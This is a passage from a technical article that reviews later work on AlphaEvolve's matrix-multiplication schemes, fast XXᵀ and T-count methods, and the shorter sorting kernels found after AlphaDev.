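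No such theorem covers 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, so it was an open question whether any transformed version of AlphaEvolve's scheme would be free of i. Dumas and colleagues studied the scheme's symmetries, the transformations that only reorder its 48 products, and found a choice of U, V and W that makes every coefficient rational. In their printed version, the coefficients inside the brackets are all −1, 0 or 1, and the fractions ½, ¼ and ⅛ appear where the products are added up.

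Transformations of this kind never change the number of products, so they could match 48 but not beat it. They did make the scheme work in more number systems. The rational scheme is valid wherever division by 2 is possible, which includes the rational, real and complex numbers and arithmetic modulo any odd prime, but it does not work modulo 2. There are therefore two 4×4 records, 47 products in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0 and 48 where 2 has an inverse.

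Bläser's lower bound of 34 applies in both cases, leaving gaps of 13 and 14. Nobody knows whether the difference of one comes from the number systems or from the searches. For 5×5 matrices, a similar difference disappeared when someone found a better scheme.

### What 48 is worth for large matrices

Unlike the 5×5 and 6×6 records, a 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications improves on Strassen's algorithm when applied recursively, lowering the exponent from about 2.807 to log₄ 48, or about 2.7925. Theoretical methods had long since reached much lower exponents, and the current best is about 2.3713, but they are not practical for matrices of ordinary size.

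The exponent leaves out a constant factor, which depends largely on the number of additions. Dumas and colleagues arranged their scheme so that multiplying two n×n matrices takes about 10.84n^2.7925 operations. A well-known variant of Strassen's method takes about 6n^2.807, so the new scheme needs fewer operations only when n exceeds roughly 10¹⁷, far larger than in any matrix a computer will ever hold.

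Later versions are more competitive. Converting the matrices to a suitable basis first lowers the constant to 7, although this also speeds up Strassen's method. The University of Lille's catalogue lists a 2026 variant with a constant of 7⅜, by the same three mathematicians and two others. It breaks even with the Strassen variant, whose constant is 6, at about a million rows.

Rounding errors also matter because they build up with each level of nesting. A variant by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) lowers the exponent in one bound on that growth from about 2.628, for an earlier algorithm, to about 2.386. All of these versions use 48 multiplications, so a list of records based only on multiplication count shows no progress since May 2025.

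### Schemes that assume xy = yx

For 4×4 matrices of numbers, a count lower than 48 was already known. Two years before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd had found a method that also takes 48 multiplications, as the mathematics blog cp4space (2022) pointed out the day after AlphaTensor's publication. Winograd's method relies on xy = yx, which holds for numbers but generally not for matrices.

Suppose that a row of A begins with a₁, a₂ and a column of B begins with b₁, b₂. The corresponding entry of the product contains a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and Winograd's method computes this as

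a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

This takes three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ depends only on the row and b₁b₂ only on the column, so the method computes each once and uses it four times. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs two mixed products, which makes 32. Each of the four rows and four columns needs two more products, which adds 16 for a total of 48.

Abraham Waksman saved two more multiplications in 1970 by using a second mixed product, (a₁ − b₂)(a₂ − b₁). Adding it to the first gives 2(a₁a₂ + b₁b₂), which is twice the correction the entry needs, so the method has to divide by 2. Only the seven entries in the first row and first column of the result require this second product. Each correction is a row part plus a column part, so the corrections for the other nine entries follow by addition and subtraction. Each of the two pairs of positions therefore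 takes 16 + 7 = 23 multiplications, for a total of 46.

A later formula by Andreas Rosowski multiplies an l×m matrix by an m×n one using m(ln + l + n − 1)/2 multiplications, or slightly more when m is odd and n is even (Wood, 2025, *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs*). For 4×4 matrices this is again 46. For 3×3 it is 21, two fewer than Laderman's 23, and for 5×5 it is 85, eight fewer than Moosbauer and Poole's 93. The 3×3 result doesn't conflict with Tomar's proof that 23 multiplications are needed modulo 2, because that proof covers only schemes in which every product multiplies a combination of entries from A by a combination of entries from B.

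Winograd's identity breaks down as soon as the entries are themselves matrices. With blocks in place of numbers,

(A₁ + B₂)(A₂ + B₁) = A₁A₂ + A₁B₁ + B₂A₂ + B₂B₁.

The result should contain A₂B₂, but the expansion has B₂A₂, which is generally a different matrix. Subtracting separate row and column terms cannot fix this. Recursion applies a scheme to blocks, so a scheme of this kind can be used only at the last level of a recursion, where the blocks are single numbers.

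Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) noted in a footnote to *AlphaEvolve* that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that these did not correspond to decompositions of the multiplication tensor and could not be applied recursively. *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, quotes the footnote, but participants were still unsure which numbers applied to which matrices. One proposed changing the thread's title to say that the new 4×4 method was for complex values. Google DeepMind's announcement called Strassen's the best earlier method "in this setting", and the claim would have been false without that qualification.

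In June 2025, Wood adapted the flip-graph search to matrices whose entries commute. The search matched the best known multiplication counts for every combination of sizes up to 5×5 but improved none. A version that divides the entries into two groups before an ordinary flip-graph search ran about 30 times faster, but at some sizes it needed more multiplications than the best known schemes. The best known counts already came from a general formula, and the fact that a computer search reproduced them exactly at every size is mild evidence that they are hard to beat.

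### Moving between matrix formats

AlphaEvolve's developers also reported schemes for rectangular matrices. Each size is a separate problem, called a format, and 3×4×7 means multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one. Kauers and Wood's *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (October 2025) reports the most systematic later search of these formats.

An ordinary flip graph contains schemes for only one format. The *meta flip graph* joins the graphs of all formats with two more kinds of link. An *extension* enlarges one side of the format by one. To get from 3×4×5 to 3×4×6, for example, the program keeps the existing scheme for the first five columns of the result and computes the sixth with the usual method, which takes 12 multiplications. A *projection* shrinks one side by one. It sets a row or column of the input to zero, which removes some products and leaves a valid scheme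 for the smaller format. After each step, the program uses random flips and occasional plus moves to try to reduce the number of multiplications.

Arai and his colleagues had already used extensions to reach their 94-multiplication scheme for 5×5 matrices. They started at 2×2 and enlarged one side at a time, which took much less computing than starting from the usual 5×5 method. Kauers and Wood followed most of the 11-step routes from 2×2×2 that visit no format twice, 1,245 in all. Three formats improved by one multiplication each. One improvement turned up on seven routes, and the other two turned up on one route each.

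A second version of the search joined any two smaller schemes that fit together, and a worse starting point could lead to a better result. For 3×4×6, schemes built from 3×4×5 and 3×4×1 started at 58 multiplications and came down to 56, while schemes built from two copies of 3×2×6 started at 60 and came down to 54. In the searches from Moosbauer and Poole's schemes, eight of the 25 successful routes passed through a format where the search had not matched the existing record. A program that kept only record-setting schemes at every stage would have missed those improvements.

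Kauers and Wood also used AlphaEvolve's schemes as starting points, as Kauers and Moosbauer had done with AlphaTensor's in 2022, but with much less effect. Every improvement they reached from an AlphaEvolve scheme also turned up in another of their searches that did not use one.

### What became of AlphaEvolve's counts

The table lists the formats with the clearest later history. Where the count did not change, the last columns describe how the number systems changed.

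| Format | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later result | Found by | Method | Coefficient domain of later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4×4 | 48, complex | 48, June 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | Transformation of AlphaEvolve's scheme | Any with division by 2 |
| 3×4×7 | 63, complex | 63, June 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | Transformation of AlphaEvolve's scheme | Any with division by 2 |
| 4×4×8 | 96, complex | 96, June 2025 | Follows from the 4×4×4 result | Rational 4×4×4 scheme used twice | Any with division by 2 |
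| 3×4×8 | 74 | 73, October 2025 | Kauers and Wood | Smaller schemes joined, then flips | Rational |
| 3×5×7 | 80 | 79, October 2025 | Kauers and Wood | Smaller schemes joined, then flips | Rational |
| 4×5×6 | 90 | 89, October 2025 | Kauers and Wood | Flips from several starting points | Modulo 2 only |
| 4×4×7 | 85 | No lower count in the October 2025 search | – | – | – |

The 3×4×7 scheme had the same history as the 4×4 one. The record was 66 multiplications, AlphaEvolve reduced it to 63 with complex coefficients, and Dumas and colleagues made the coefficients rational without changing the count. Flip-graph search has not matched 63. Kauers and Wood reached 64 from their best starting point. Their search works modulo 2, where ½ does not exist, so it could neither start from the 63-multiplication scheme nor reach it.

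To get round this, they also ran searches modulo 3 and modulo 5. Both systems have a number that acts as ½. In arithmetic modulo 5, the number 3 acts as ½ because 2 × 3 = 6 = 1, and the number 2 acts as i because 2² = 4 = −1. Some of these searches matched existing records, but none set a new one.

The 96-multiplication count for 4×4×8 follows directly from the 4×4 scheme: cut the second matrix into two 4×4 halves and multiply each separately, using 48 multiplications per half. The University of Lille catalogue constructs its 4×4×8 scheme this way, so when the 4×4 scheme became rational, this one did too. The University of Lille also combines a 48-multiplication 4×4×4 block with six smaller schemes to build a 7×7 scheme. It uses 249 multiplications, one fewer than the 250 that Sedoglavic had published in 2017.

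Kauers and Wood lowered three of AlphaEvolve's counts by one each, partly by chance. They twice ran the search that joins smaller schemes, using the same settings. For 3×5×7, the first run reached 79 multiplications and the second only 80. For 3×4×8, the first reached 74 and the second 73. Both runs reached 89 for 4×5×6, as did a search that began with AlphaEvolve's 3×5×6 scheme. Either run alone would have improved only two of the three counts.

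The three improvements work over different number systems. The 79-multiplication scheme for 3×5×7 needs division by 3, and the 73-multiplication scheme for 3×4×8 has denominators with twelve different prime factors. The flip-graph walk uses only 0 and 1, so these denominators appear only when lifting converts the scheme to ordinary arithmetic. Lifting failed for the 89-multiplication scheme for 4×5×6, so AlphaEvolve's 90 remained the better count in ordinary arithmetic.

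Kauers and Wood used AlphaEvolve's schemes for 2×4×7, 2×4×8, 2×5×6, 3×5×6, 4×4×5 and 4×4×7 as starting points for their search, but did not reduce the number of multiplications for any of these formats. The University of Lille credits the 4×4×7 scheme, which uses 85 multiplications, to AlphaEvolve.

Most of AlphaEvolve's counts thus remained unbeaten for at least five months by the kind of search that had beaten AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme in three days. One possible reason is that the formats are smaller. Kauers and Wood suspect that most of the records close to 2×2×2 are already optimal, though they say nobody knows for sure. Another possible reason is that some of the schemes need ½, and the standard flip-graph search cannot find such schemes.

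### Schemes with coefficients −1, 0 and 1

A scheme whose denominators have twelve prime factors is of little use in a computer program. For each coefficient other than −1, 0 or 1, the processor has to multiply by a constant, and these operations are not included in the scheme's multiplication count. Andrew Perminov, whose 7×7 scheme with 248 multiplications was the record before September 2026, therefore built search tools that can work directly with these three values. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) describes the open-source version. Schemes found this way are valid in every number system, so they do not need lifting.

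The program packs each bracket into two whole numbers, one recording which coefficients are non-zero and the other which are negative. It can then carry out a flip with a few operations on these numbers, whereas an ordinary program would go through up to 128 entries one by one. Coefficients must be −1, 0 or 1, so a flip fails if adding them gives any other value, such as 1 + 1 = 2. The program may then try a move that adds a multiplication. If a walk goes too long without progress, it restarts from one of the last few improvements. The program also includes extensions, projections and other ways of combining formats, and can search modulo 2 or 3 and lift the results afterwards. It runs on machines ranging from a 12-core laptop to a 96-core server.

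By March 2026 Perminov had examined 680 formats, up to 16×16×16, and reported lower multiplication counts for 79 of them. For another 93, he matched the known count using only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, where earlier schemes had used larger integers or fractions. For 68 more, he matched it using integers instead of fractions. The fractions in the earlier schemes were therefore not needed to reach those counts.

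Perminov's most notable new scheme multiplies a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 one with 115 multiplications, six fewer than joining the 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4×4 to Kauers and Wood's 73-multiplication scheme for 4×4×6. A rectangular scheme can also help with large square matrices. If an n×m×p scheme uses r multiplications, nesting it with its two rotations, m×p×n and p×n×m, gives a scheme for square matrices of side nmp that uses r³. The exponent is therefore 3 log r / log(nmp). For 4×4×10 it is about 2.8048, just below Strassen's 2.8074. AlphaEvolve's 63 multiplications for 3×4×7 give 2.8052, and its 48 for 4×4 matrices give 2.7925, still well below the exponents of both rectangular schemes.

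## A matrix times its transpose, and T gates in quantum circuits

The schemes described so far multiply two unrelated matrices. Many programs instead multiply a matrix X by its transpose Xᵀ, which is X with its rows and columns exchanged. Statisticians do this to compute covariances, and some methods for training language models also use it. The result is symmetric, so a program needs to compute only the diagonal and the entries on one side of it. For n×n matrices, the usual method then takes n²(n + 1)/2 multiplications instead of n³.

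On 14 May 2025, the day Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, Rybin, Zhang and Luo (2025) presented RXTX in *XXᵗ Can Be Faster*. The algorithm multiplies a real matrix by its transpose using 5% fewer multiplications than the best earlier method, a record that lasted about five months. They found it by combining a search guided by reinforcement learning with integer programming, a standard technique for optimising choices that must be whole numbers.

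### The cost of a method that calls itself

Divide X into four blocks, with X₁ and X₂ in the top row and X₃ and X₄ in the bottom row. Three blocks of XXᵀ are then enough, because the top right is the transpose of the bottom left:

- top left: X₁X₁ᵀ + X₂X₂ᵀ
- bottom left: X₃X₁ᵀ + X₄X₂ᵀ
- bottom right: X₃X₃ᵀ + X₄X₄ᵀ

Four of these six products are again a matrix times its own transpose, so the method can call itself to compute them. The other two, in the bottom left, multiply different matrices and need a general method such as Strassen's.

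Let γ be the cost of XXᵀ as a fraction of the cost of a general product of the same size, computed with Strassen's method. Strassen's method uses seven products of half-size blocks, so each of these costs 1/7 of a full-size product. Each recursive call costs γ/7. Together,

γ = (4γ + 2)/7, which gives γ = 2/3.

The additions that combine the blocks grow much more slowly than the products, so they do not change this fraction for large matrices. *Efficiently Parallelizable Strassen-Based Multiplication of a Matrix by its Transpose* (Arrigoni and Massini, 2021) describes an algorithm that achieves this fraction.

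RXTX divides X into 4×4 blocks instead. A general product of two such blocks costs 1/49 of the full-size one, so a method with r recursive calls and g general products satisfies

γ = (rγ + g)/49, which gives γ = g/(49 − r).

Applying the older method twice also gives a 4×4 method. Each of the four recursive calls from the first application becomes four smaller calls and two general products, and each of the two general products becomes seven. So r = 16 and g = 8 + 14 = 22, and the formula gives 22/33, or 2/3 as before. RXTX has r = 8 and g = 26, so its factor is 26/41, or about 0.634.

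RXTX needs 34 products compared with 38, about 10% fewer, but it reduces computation by only about 5%. The saving is smaller because RXTX makes eight fewer recursive calls but needs four more general products, and each general product takes more computation than a recursive call.

### Cheaper methods with the same number of products

The next improvement came from work on language models. In causal attention, a model compares each position in a text with itself and the positions before it. The data for the comparison are in two matrices, Q and K, and the program needs only the lower half of QKᵀ. *Exact Causal Attention with 10% Fewer Operations* (Rybin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to compute this half from 24 full block products and ten more for which only half of each product is needed. Setting both Q and K to X makes the method compute XXᵀ, with r = 10, g = 24 and a factor of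 24/39 = 8/13, or about 0.615. All three RXTX researchers took part, so they were the first to beat their own record.

The method also saves work if the program multiplies the blocks in the ordinary way. A full block product then takes 1/64 of the work of a general product, and a half product takes 1/128. The total is 29/64, or about 0.453, compared with 0.5 for the usual way of computing half the result. Recursion lowers the total to 4/9. But Rybin and colleagues warn that their method cannot speed up FlashAttention, a widely used attention program for graphics processors, because the method has to store large intermediate results that FlashAttention does not.

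*Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta, 2025) then applied the random walks that had improved AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme. The first version, from November 2025, presented a scheme with r = 10 and g = 24 as an improvement on RXTX. A revised version lists 8/13 as the previous best and gives a scheme with r = 12 and g = 22, which lowers the factor to 22/37, or about 0.595. The search found this scheme in ten minutes on a 48-core machine.

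| 4×4 block method for real matrices | Recursive calls | General products | Total | Cost relative to Strassen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older 2×2 method, applied twice | 16 | 22 | 38 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| RXTX, May 2025 | 8 | 26 | 34 | 26/41 ≈ 0.634 |
| Rybin and colleagues, October 2025 | 10 | 24 | 34 | 8/13 ≈ 0.615 |
| Khoruzhii and colleagues, revised version | 12 | 22 | 34 | 22/37 ≈ 0.595 |

The total has stayed at 34 since May 2025. Since then, replacing general products with recursive calls has alone reduced the amount of computation by about 6%, with no other source of improvement.

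A product can count as a recursive call even if it is not of the form YYᵀ. The diagonal blocks of XXᵀ are symmetric, so if a product contributes only to those blocks, the program needs only half of it. In the scheme with 12 calls, for example, X₃₄(X₃₁ + X₃₄)ᵀ contributes only to the third diagonal block. The scheme can compute this half by calling itself, because it does not require the second matrix to be the transpose of the first.

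Khoruzhii and colleagues also borrowed an idea from RXTX. Early experiments showed that recursive calls could often supply the top-left and bottom-right blocks of the result, so they removed these two blocks from the problem and searched for a scheme for the rest. In the final 4×4 scheme, each of the two corner blocks is a sum of four recursive calls, and 26 products are used to compute the remaining blocks.

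Their program looks for schemes with few products and only afterwards counts how many of these can be recursive calls. Nobody has shown that this leads to the lowest factor. A scheme with 35 products, 16 of them recursive, would have a factor of 19/33, or about 0.576, and beat every method in the table despite its extra product. Khoruzhii and colleagues say that how to pursue several such goals at once is an open problem.

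Schemes with fewer blocks can also be competitive. Their 3×3 scheme has 17 products, nine recursive and eight general. With Strassen's exponent, a general product of these blocks takes about 1/21.85 as many operations as the full-size product. The factor is therefore 8/(21.85 − 9), or about 0.623, which is lower than the factor for RXTX.

### Reusing the transpose of a product

*On Fast Multiplication of a Matrix by its Transpose* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2020) had already given a better method for complex numbers. The method computes XXᵀ for 2×2 blocks with three recursive calls and two general products, so the factor is 2/(7 − 3) = 1/2. Applied twice, it takes 29 products for 4×4 blocks, five fewer than the schemes in the table.

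They started from Strassen's seven products and looked for a transformed version suited to this problem. In the version they chose, three products have the form YYᵀ and can be recursive calls. One product contributes only to the top-right block, which doesn't need to be computed, and another is the transpose of a product already computed. This leaves five products to compute.

The transformation requires a matrix Y for which YYᵀ = −I, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Over the complex numbers, the number i works because i² = −1. In arithmetic modulo 5, the number 2 can replace i. No single number works modulo 3, but the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) does. The squares in each row add up to 2, which equals −1 modulo 3. No such matrix exists over the real numbers, because every diagonal entry of YYᵀ is a sum of squares and can't be negative.

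The method also applies to real matrices, since they are complex matrices too, but each complex multiplication takes about three real ones, which outweighs the saving. RXTX could therefore set a record for real matrices with a factor well above 1/2.

The flip-graph search could not have found the five-product method in any number system, because its schemes may add and subtract products but not transpose them. For 2×2 blocks, Khoruzhii and colleagues report no scheme with fewer than six products, either modulo 2 or modulo 3, although the method of Dumas and colleagues works in both. Because of this restriction, the search also never tested whether reusing transposes might help with larger blocks in real matrices, which limits what can be concluded about real matrices from the 34-product schemes.

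### A record that needed division by 2

Khoruzhii and colleagues searched 15 kinds of product: the product of two general matrices, and 14 kinds in which at least one matrix has a special form or the second is the transpose of the first. They improved the multiplicative factor in the amount of computation for 13 of these 14. They also beat AlphaTensor's count for multiplying a skew-symmetric 3×3 matrix by a general one. A skew-symmetric matrix has zeros on its diagonal, and each entry on one side is the negative of its mirror image on the other.

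AlphaTensor had found an efficient way to multiply such a matrix by a single column. Using it on each of three columns takes 15 multiplications. Khoruzhii and colleagues found a scheme with 14, but only by running the flip-graph search modulo 3. Their search modulo 2 got no lower than 15. The new scheme needs the coefficient ½, which has a counterpart modulo 3 but not modulo 2.

A smaller scheme from the same search shows how ½ can help. Take two symmetric 2×2 matrices, the first with rows (a, b) and (b, d) and the second with rows (e, f) and (f, h). Two of the products are

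p = (a + b)(e + f)/2 and q = (a − b)(e − f)/2.

Their sum is ae + bf, which is the top-left entry of the result. Their difference is af + be. Subtracting a third product, b(e − h), turns this into af + bh, the top-right entry. The products (a − d)f and (b − d)(f − h) complete the other two entries. This scheme uses five multiplications, while the best earlier one used six.

Unlike Kauers and Wood's earlier searches modulo 3, these searches set new records, but they missed some schemes that need ½. For multiplying two general 4×4 matrices, the best scheme they found used 49 multiplications, although one with 48 was already known.

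### How early a search can stop

Several counts from these searches are known to be too high. Khoruzhii and colleagues searched each combination of size, problem and number system for up to 24 hours on one machine. For two general 5×5 matrices modulo 3, their search only reduced the count from 125 multiplications to 124. Their search modulo 2 found a scheme with 97 multiplications that could be lifted to integer coefficients. Every integer scheme also works modulo 3, so 97 multiplications are enough there too, and Moosbauer and Poole's scheme lowers this to 93.

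The search for XXᵀ is a closer comparison. Computing one triangular half of a product is the same tensor problem as multiplying a triangular matrix by a general one, with the tensor's three directions reordered. Any scheme for one therefore gives a scheme for the other with the same number of multiplications. For 5×5 matrices modulo 3, the search stopped at 74 for the transpose problem and at 70 for the triangular one. The difference of four comes from the search. Both counts are too high, because the searches modulo 2 reached 63 for both problems and the resulting schemes could be lifted to the integers, so they also work modulo 3.

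These errors don't apply directly to the 4×4 scheme for XXᵀ, because that problem is smaller and the searches modulo 2 and modulo 3 both reached 34. But both searches followed the same basic procedure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

### What is proven about XXᵀ

The scheme with 34 products gives only an upper bound on the tensor rank for this problem. Even a proof that 33 products are too few would not settle the minimum number of operations, because that number also depends on how many of the products are recursive calls, and because the tensor problem doesn't cover methods that reuse transposes.

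The known lower bounds concern 2×2 blocks. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) also gives a method with five multiplications, three of them recursive, and proves that no five-multiplication method can have more than three recursive calls, so none can have a factor below 1/2. In *Some fast algorithms multiplying a matrix by its adjoint* (2021), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic ruled out methods that use four multiplications and the transpose of one of the resulting products. They describe this as a partial answer to whether five is the minimum, since a method with four multiplications might reuse more than one transpose.

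A more general argument shows that lowering γ far enough would also speed up ordinary matrix multiplication. Khoruzhii and colleagues place a matrix A above the transpose of another matrix B and call the result X. One block of XXᵀ is then AB, so any method for XXᵀ can also multiply two unrelated matrices. If A and B are n×n, adding columns of zeros makes X a square matrix of side 2n. Doubling the side multiplies the work in Strassen's method by seven, so computing AB this way would take 7γ times as much work as using Strassen's method directly. If γ were below 1/7, the method for XXᵀ would therefore multiply general matrices faster than Strassen's method, which it uses internally.

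The argument shows only that a factor below 1/7, or about 0.143, would also be a breakthrough in general matrix multiplication. It doesn't prove that 1/7 is a limit, because methods faster than Strassen's exist. Factors between 1/7 and the current 0.595 may still be possible.

### T gates

Tensor rank is also useful for quantum circuits. A circuit consists of basic operations, called gates, that act on quantum bits, or qubits. In a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which corrects its own errors as it runs, the *T gate* requires the most resources, so engineers try to reduce a circuit's *T-count*, the number of T gates it needs.

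A T gate changes the phase of a quantum state by one eighth of a full turn if a bit is 1. Cheaper gates can first combine several bits into their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the T gate can then act on that. Suppose a circuit has to change the phase by half a turn, or four eighths, only if three bits x, y and z are all 1. Writing ⊕ for parity,

4xyz = x + y + z − (x ⊕ y) − (y ⊕ z) − (x ⊕ z) + (x ⊕ y ⊕ z).

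If all three bits are 1, the right-hand side is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4, and for every other combination it is 0. Each of the seven terms takes one T gate or its inverse, so seven gates are enough.

For circuits of this kind, a list of zeros and ones records which bits enter each parity. Using the same list in all three directions of a tensor gives a rank-one block. Two sets of T gates are equivalent, apart from gates that are easy to implement, if their blocks have the same sum modulo 2. Minimising the T-count therefore means writing a tensor as a sum of as few blocks as possible, as in matrix multiplication, except that the three lists in each block must be identical.

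Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues built AlphaTensor-Quantum, which searches for such sums with deep reinforcement learning (*Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor*, 2024). It can also use *gadgets*, constructions that save T gates, typically by using extra qubits. One known gadget performs the three-bit operation above with four T gates instead of seven. Comparing a count that includes gadgets with one that excludes them would therefore make the search look better than it is.

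Ruiz and colleagues report that, even without gadgets, AlphaTensor-Quantum achieved lower T-counts than existing methods on a set of arithmetic circuits. For arithmetic used in Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers, and for circuits used to simulate chemistry, it automatically found the best human-designed solutions but did not improve on them.

"Existing methods" here means those available in February 2024. Vandaele presented conventional algorithms for the same task that July in *Lower T-count with faster algorithms* (2024), so the February comparison does not include them. A comparison must use the same circuits and the same rule on gadgets to show that either approach beats the other. Even then, the approach with the lower total over a benchmark may have a higher count on some circuits. The *Reusability Report* (2025) applied AlphaTensor-Quantum to general quantum circuits beyond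 its original benchmarks.

As with matrix schemes, a sum of R blocks shows only that R T gates are enough. Matching the best human design doesn't establish a lower limit, because both designs may use more T gates than necessary. Even a proof of the minimum for circuits without gadgets would not apply to circuits with them, which can need fewer T gates. In the three-bit example, using a gadget reduces the number from seven to four.

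## AlphaDev's sorting programs and the exhaustive search that ranked them

The shortest possible sorting program depends on which processor instructions it may use, and this led to a dispute over one of AlphaDev's results. In June 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) presented AlphaDev's programs for sorting three, four and five numbers. It also reported a proof that no program for three numbers has fewer than AlphaDev's 17 instructions. A month later, an independent researcher published two shorter programs. An exhaustive search then found that 17 is the minimum for the kinds of instruction AlphaDev used, but that more than a thousand other 17-instruction programs ran faster than AlphaDev's in a speed test.

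Computers run such small programs very often, because a library routine sorts a long list by splitting it into ever shorter pieces and calling a small program to sort the shortest ones. A *sorting kernel* is a short program that sorts a fixed small number of values without branches, so it executes the same instructions in the same order whatever the values are.

### How a sorting kernel works

A kernel loads the values from memory into registers (the processor's own storage slots), rearranges them, and stores them back in memory. AlphaDev's kernels rearrange the values with three kinds of instruction. A *move* copies a value from one place to another. A *compare* records which of two values is larger. A *conditional move* copies a value only if the last comparison had a particular outcome.

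A kernel usually follows a *sorting network*, a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps that each put two values in order. Each step takes four instructions: a move that saves a copy of one value, a compare, and two conditional moves. The smallest networks for three, four and five values have 3, 5 and 9 steps. Adding one load and one store for each value brings the totals to 18, 28 and 46 instructions, which Mankowitz and colleagues used as the human benchmarks.

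| Values to sort | Compare-and-swap steps | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 instructions | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 46 | 42 |

For sorting five values, DeepMind added AlphaDev's 43-instruction program to the C++ library libc++ instead of its 42-instruction one, because the longer program led to more efficient C++ code. A variant of AlphaDev also saved three instructions for six values, two for seven and one for eight.

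### The instruction AlphaDev removed

The saving for three values comes from the last step of the network. Call the values a, b and c. The first step puts b and c in order, giving a smaller value s and a larger value l. The second step compares a with l. The larger of these is the largest of all three values, and the smaller, m = min(a, l), goes on to the third step, which compares m with s. The smallest value overall is therefore

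min(m, s) = min(min(a, l), s) = min(a, s).

The last equality holds because s is never larger than l, so l can't be the only smallest value. AlphaDev's program uses this shortcut, which its developers call the swap move.

Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, traced the shortcut to a single line of the program. After the second step, one register still holds a, while others hold m and s. The usual third step copies m over a, then replaces the copy with s unless m is smaller than s. But m is either a or l, and l is never smaller than s, so whenever m is smaller than s, it must equal a, which the register already held. The program therefore works equally well without the copying instruction.

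Justine also ran a translation of the program fragment printed in the AlphaDev paper. Given 3, 1 and 2, it returned 2, 1 and 3. The fragment covers only the last two steps of the network and works only if an earlier step has already put two of the values in the right order.

AlphaDev found a similar saving, the copy move, in a network for eight values. One part of that network computes min(A, C, D) at a point where D is always at least min(A, C), so leaving out D saves an instruction without changing the result.

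### Fourteen instructions, then fifteen

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort 3". They enumerated about 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with rules for skipping some of them. They considered the method infeasible for sorting four or more values.

In July 2023, Neri published a 14-instruction program in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. It puts the first two values in order and compares the larger with the third. If the third is at least as large, the program stores the values and stops. Otherwise it swaps the second and third values and jumps back to put the first two in order again. The third value is now the largest, so the program stops after this second round.

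The program is 14 instructions long. It executes 10 instructions if the third value was already the largest. Otherwise, a second round repeats part of the code, and it executes 20. Neri acknowledged that a loop is an obvious way to shorten a program and that the claim might have been meant only for programs without branches, so he added a 15-instruction program without branches.

This program first makes all three comparisons. Some processor instructions can add the result of a comparison directly to a number, so the program combines the three results into one number with eight possible values. It then uses a table to look up where each input should go. For 3, 1 and 2, the second input is smaller than the first, the third is not smaller than the second, and the third is smaller than the first. The table entries for this combination send the first input to the last place, the second to the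 first place and the third to the middle. Two of the eight combinations are impossible. The table has 24 entries, which take up memory but don't count as instructions.

Neri does not mention that the 15-instruction program can missort negative numbers. It reads each comparison from the processor's carry flag, which treats the values as unsigned, so a negative number counts as a very large one. Given 1, −1 and 2, the printed program returns 1, 2 and −1, while AlphaDev's program sorts them correctly. The 14-instruction program does not rely on the carry flag and handles negative numbers, so the claim is still false as worded.

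The claim can hold only for the instructions AlphaDev could choose from. In the supplement to their paper, Mankowitz and colleagues define the programs for a fixed number of values as sequences of moves, compares and conditional moves. These programs cannot loop, add the results of comparisons or use one value to look up another in a table. Like the coefficient domain of a matrix scheme, this restriction limits which programs a proven minimum applies to.

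Neri also challenged the claim that AlphaDev's programs were faster than the best human ones. He wrote the ordinary three-step network in plain C++, which two recent compilers translated into 18 processor instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program. On 32,768 randomly chosen test cases, AlphaDev's program took 1.06 to 1.29 times as long as Neri's, depending on the compiler and the processor. Neri did not claim to have invented the code and thought someone had very likely written it before.

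### Nine instructions that act on several values at once

In September 2023, the software developer mimicry departed further from AlphaDev's rules by using vector instructions, which act on several values at once. *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), mimicry's account of its own programs, describes one that sorts three values with 9 instructions, compared with AlphaDev's 17, and one that sorts four values with 12, compared with AlphaDev's 28.

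The 12-instruction program uses two vector instructions to compare all six pairs of values, then combines the results into a number. This number selects one of 64 rearrangements stored in a table of about a kilobyte. One further instruction applies the rearrangement to all four values, so the program never swaps them in pairs. Engineers at mimicry devised this approach and used the company's search software to work out the details. They thought AlphaDev might have found similar programs if its developers had set it the same problem.

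mimicry measured an average of 1.09 nanoseconds per sort across four processors for its four-value program and 2.62 for AlphaDev's. Its 9-instruction program for three values had a smaller advantage, averaging 1.63 nanoseconds compared with 1.88. On one older AMD design, that program was 9% slower than AlphaDev's because loading and storing three values in a register built for four is slow on that processor. mimicry also includes a 14-instruction program for unsigned numbers that uses no vector instructions and was faster on average than the 9-instruction program, at 1.43 nanoseconds.

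### Searching every program

All of these programs break AlphaDev's rules, so we can't tell from them whether 17 is the minimum under those rules. Ullrich and Hack (2024) checked whether it is in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, using a search that runs on an ordinary laptop. They presented the work in March 2025 at CGO, a conference on generating and optimising program code.

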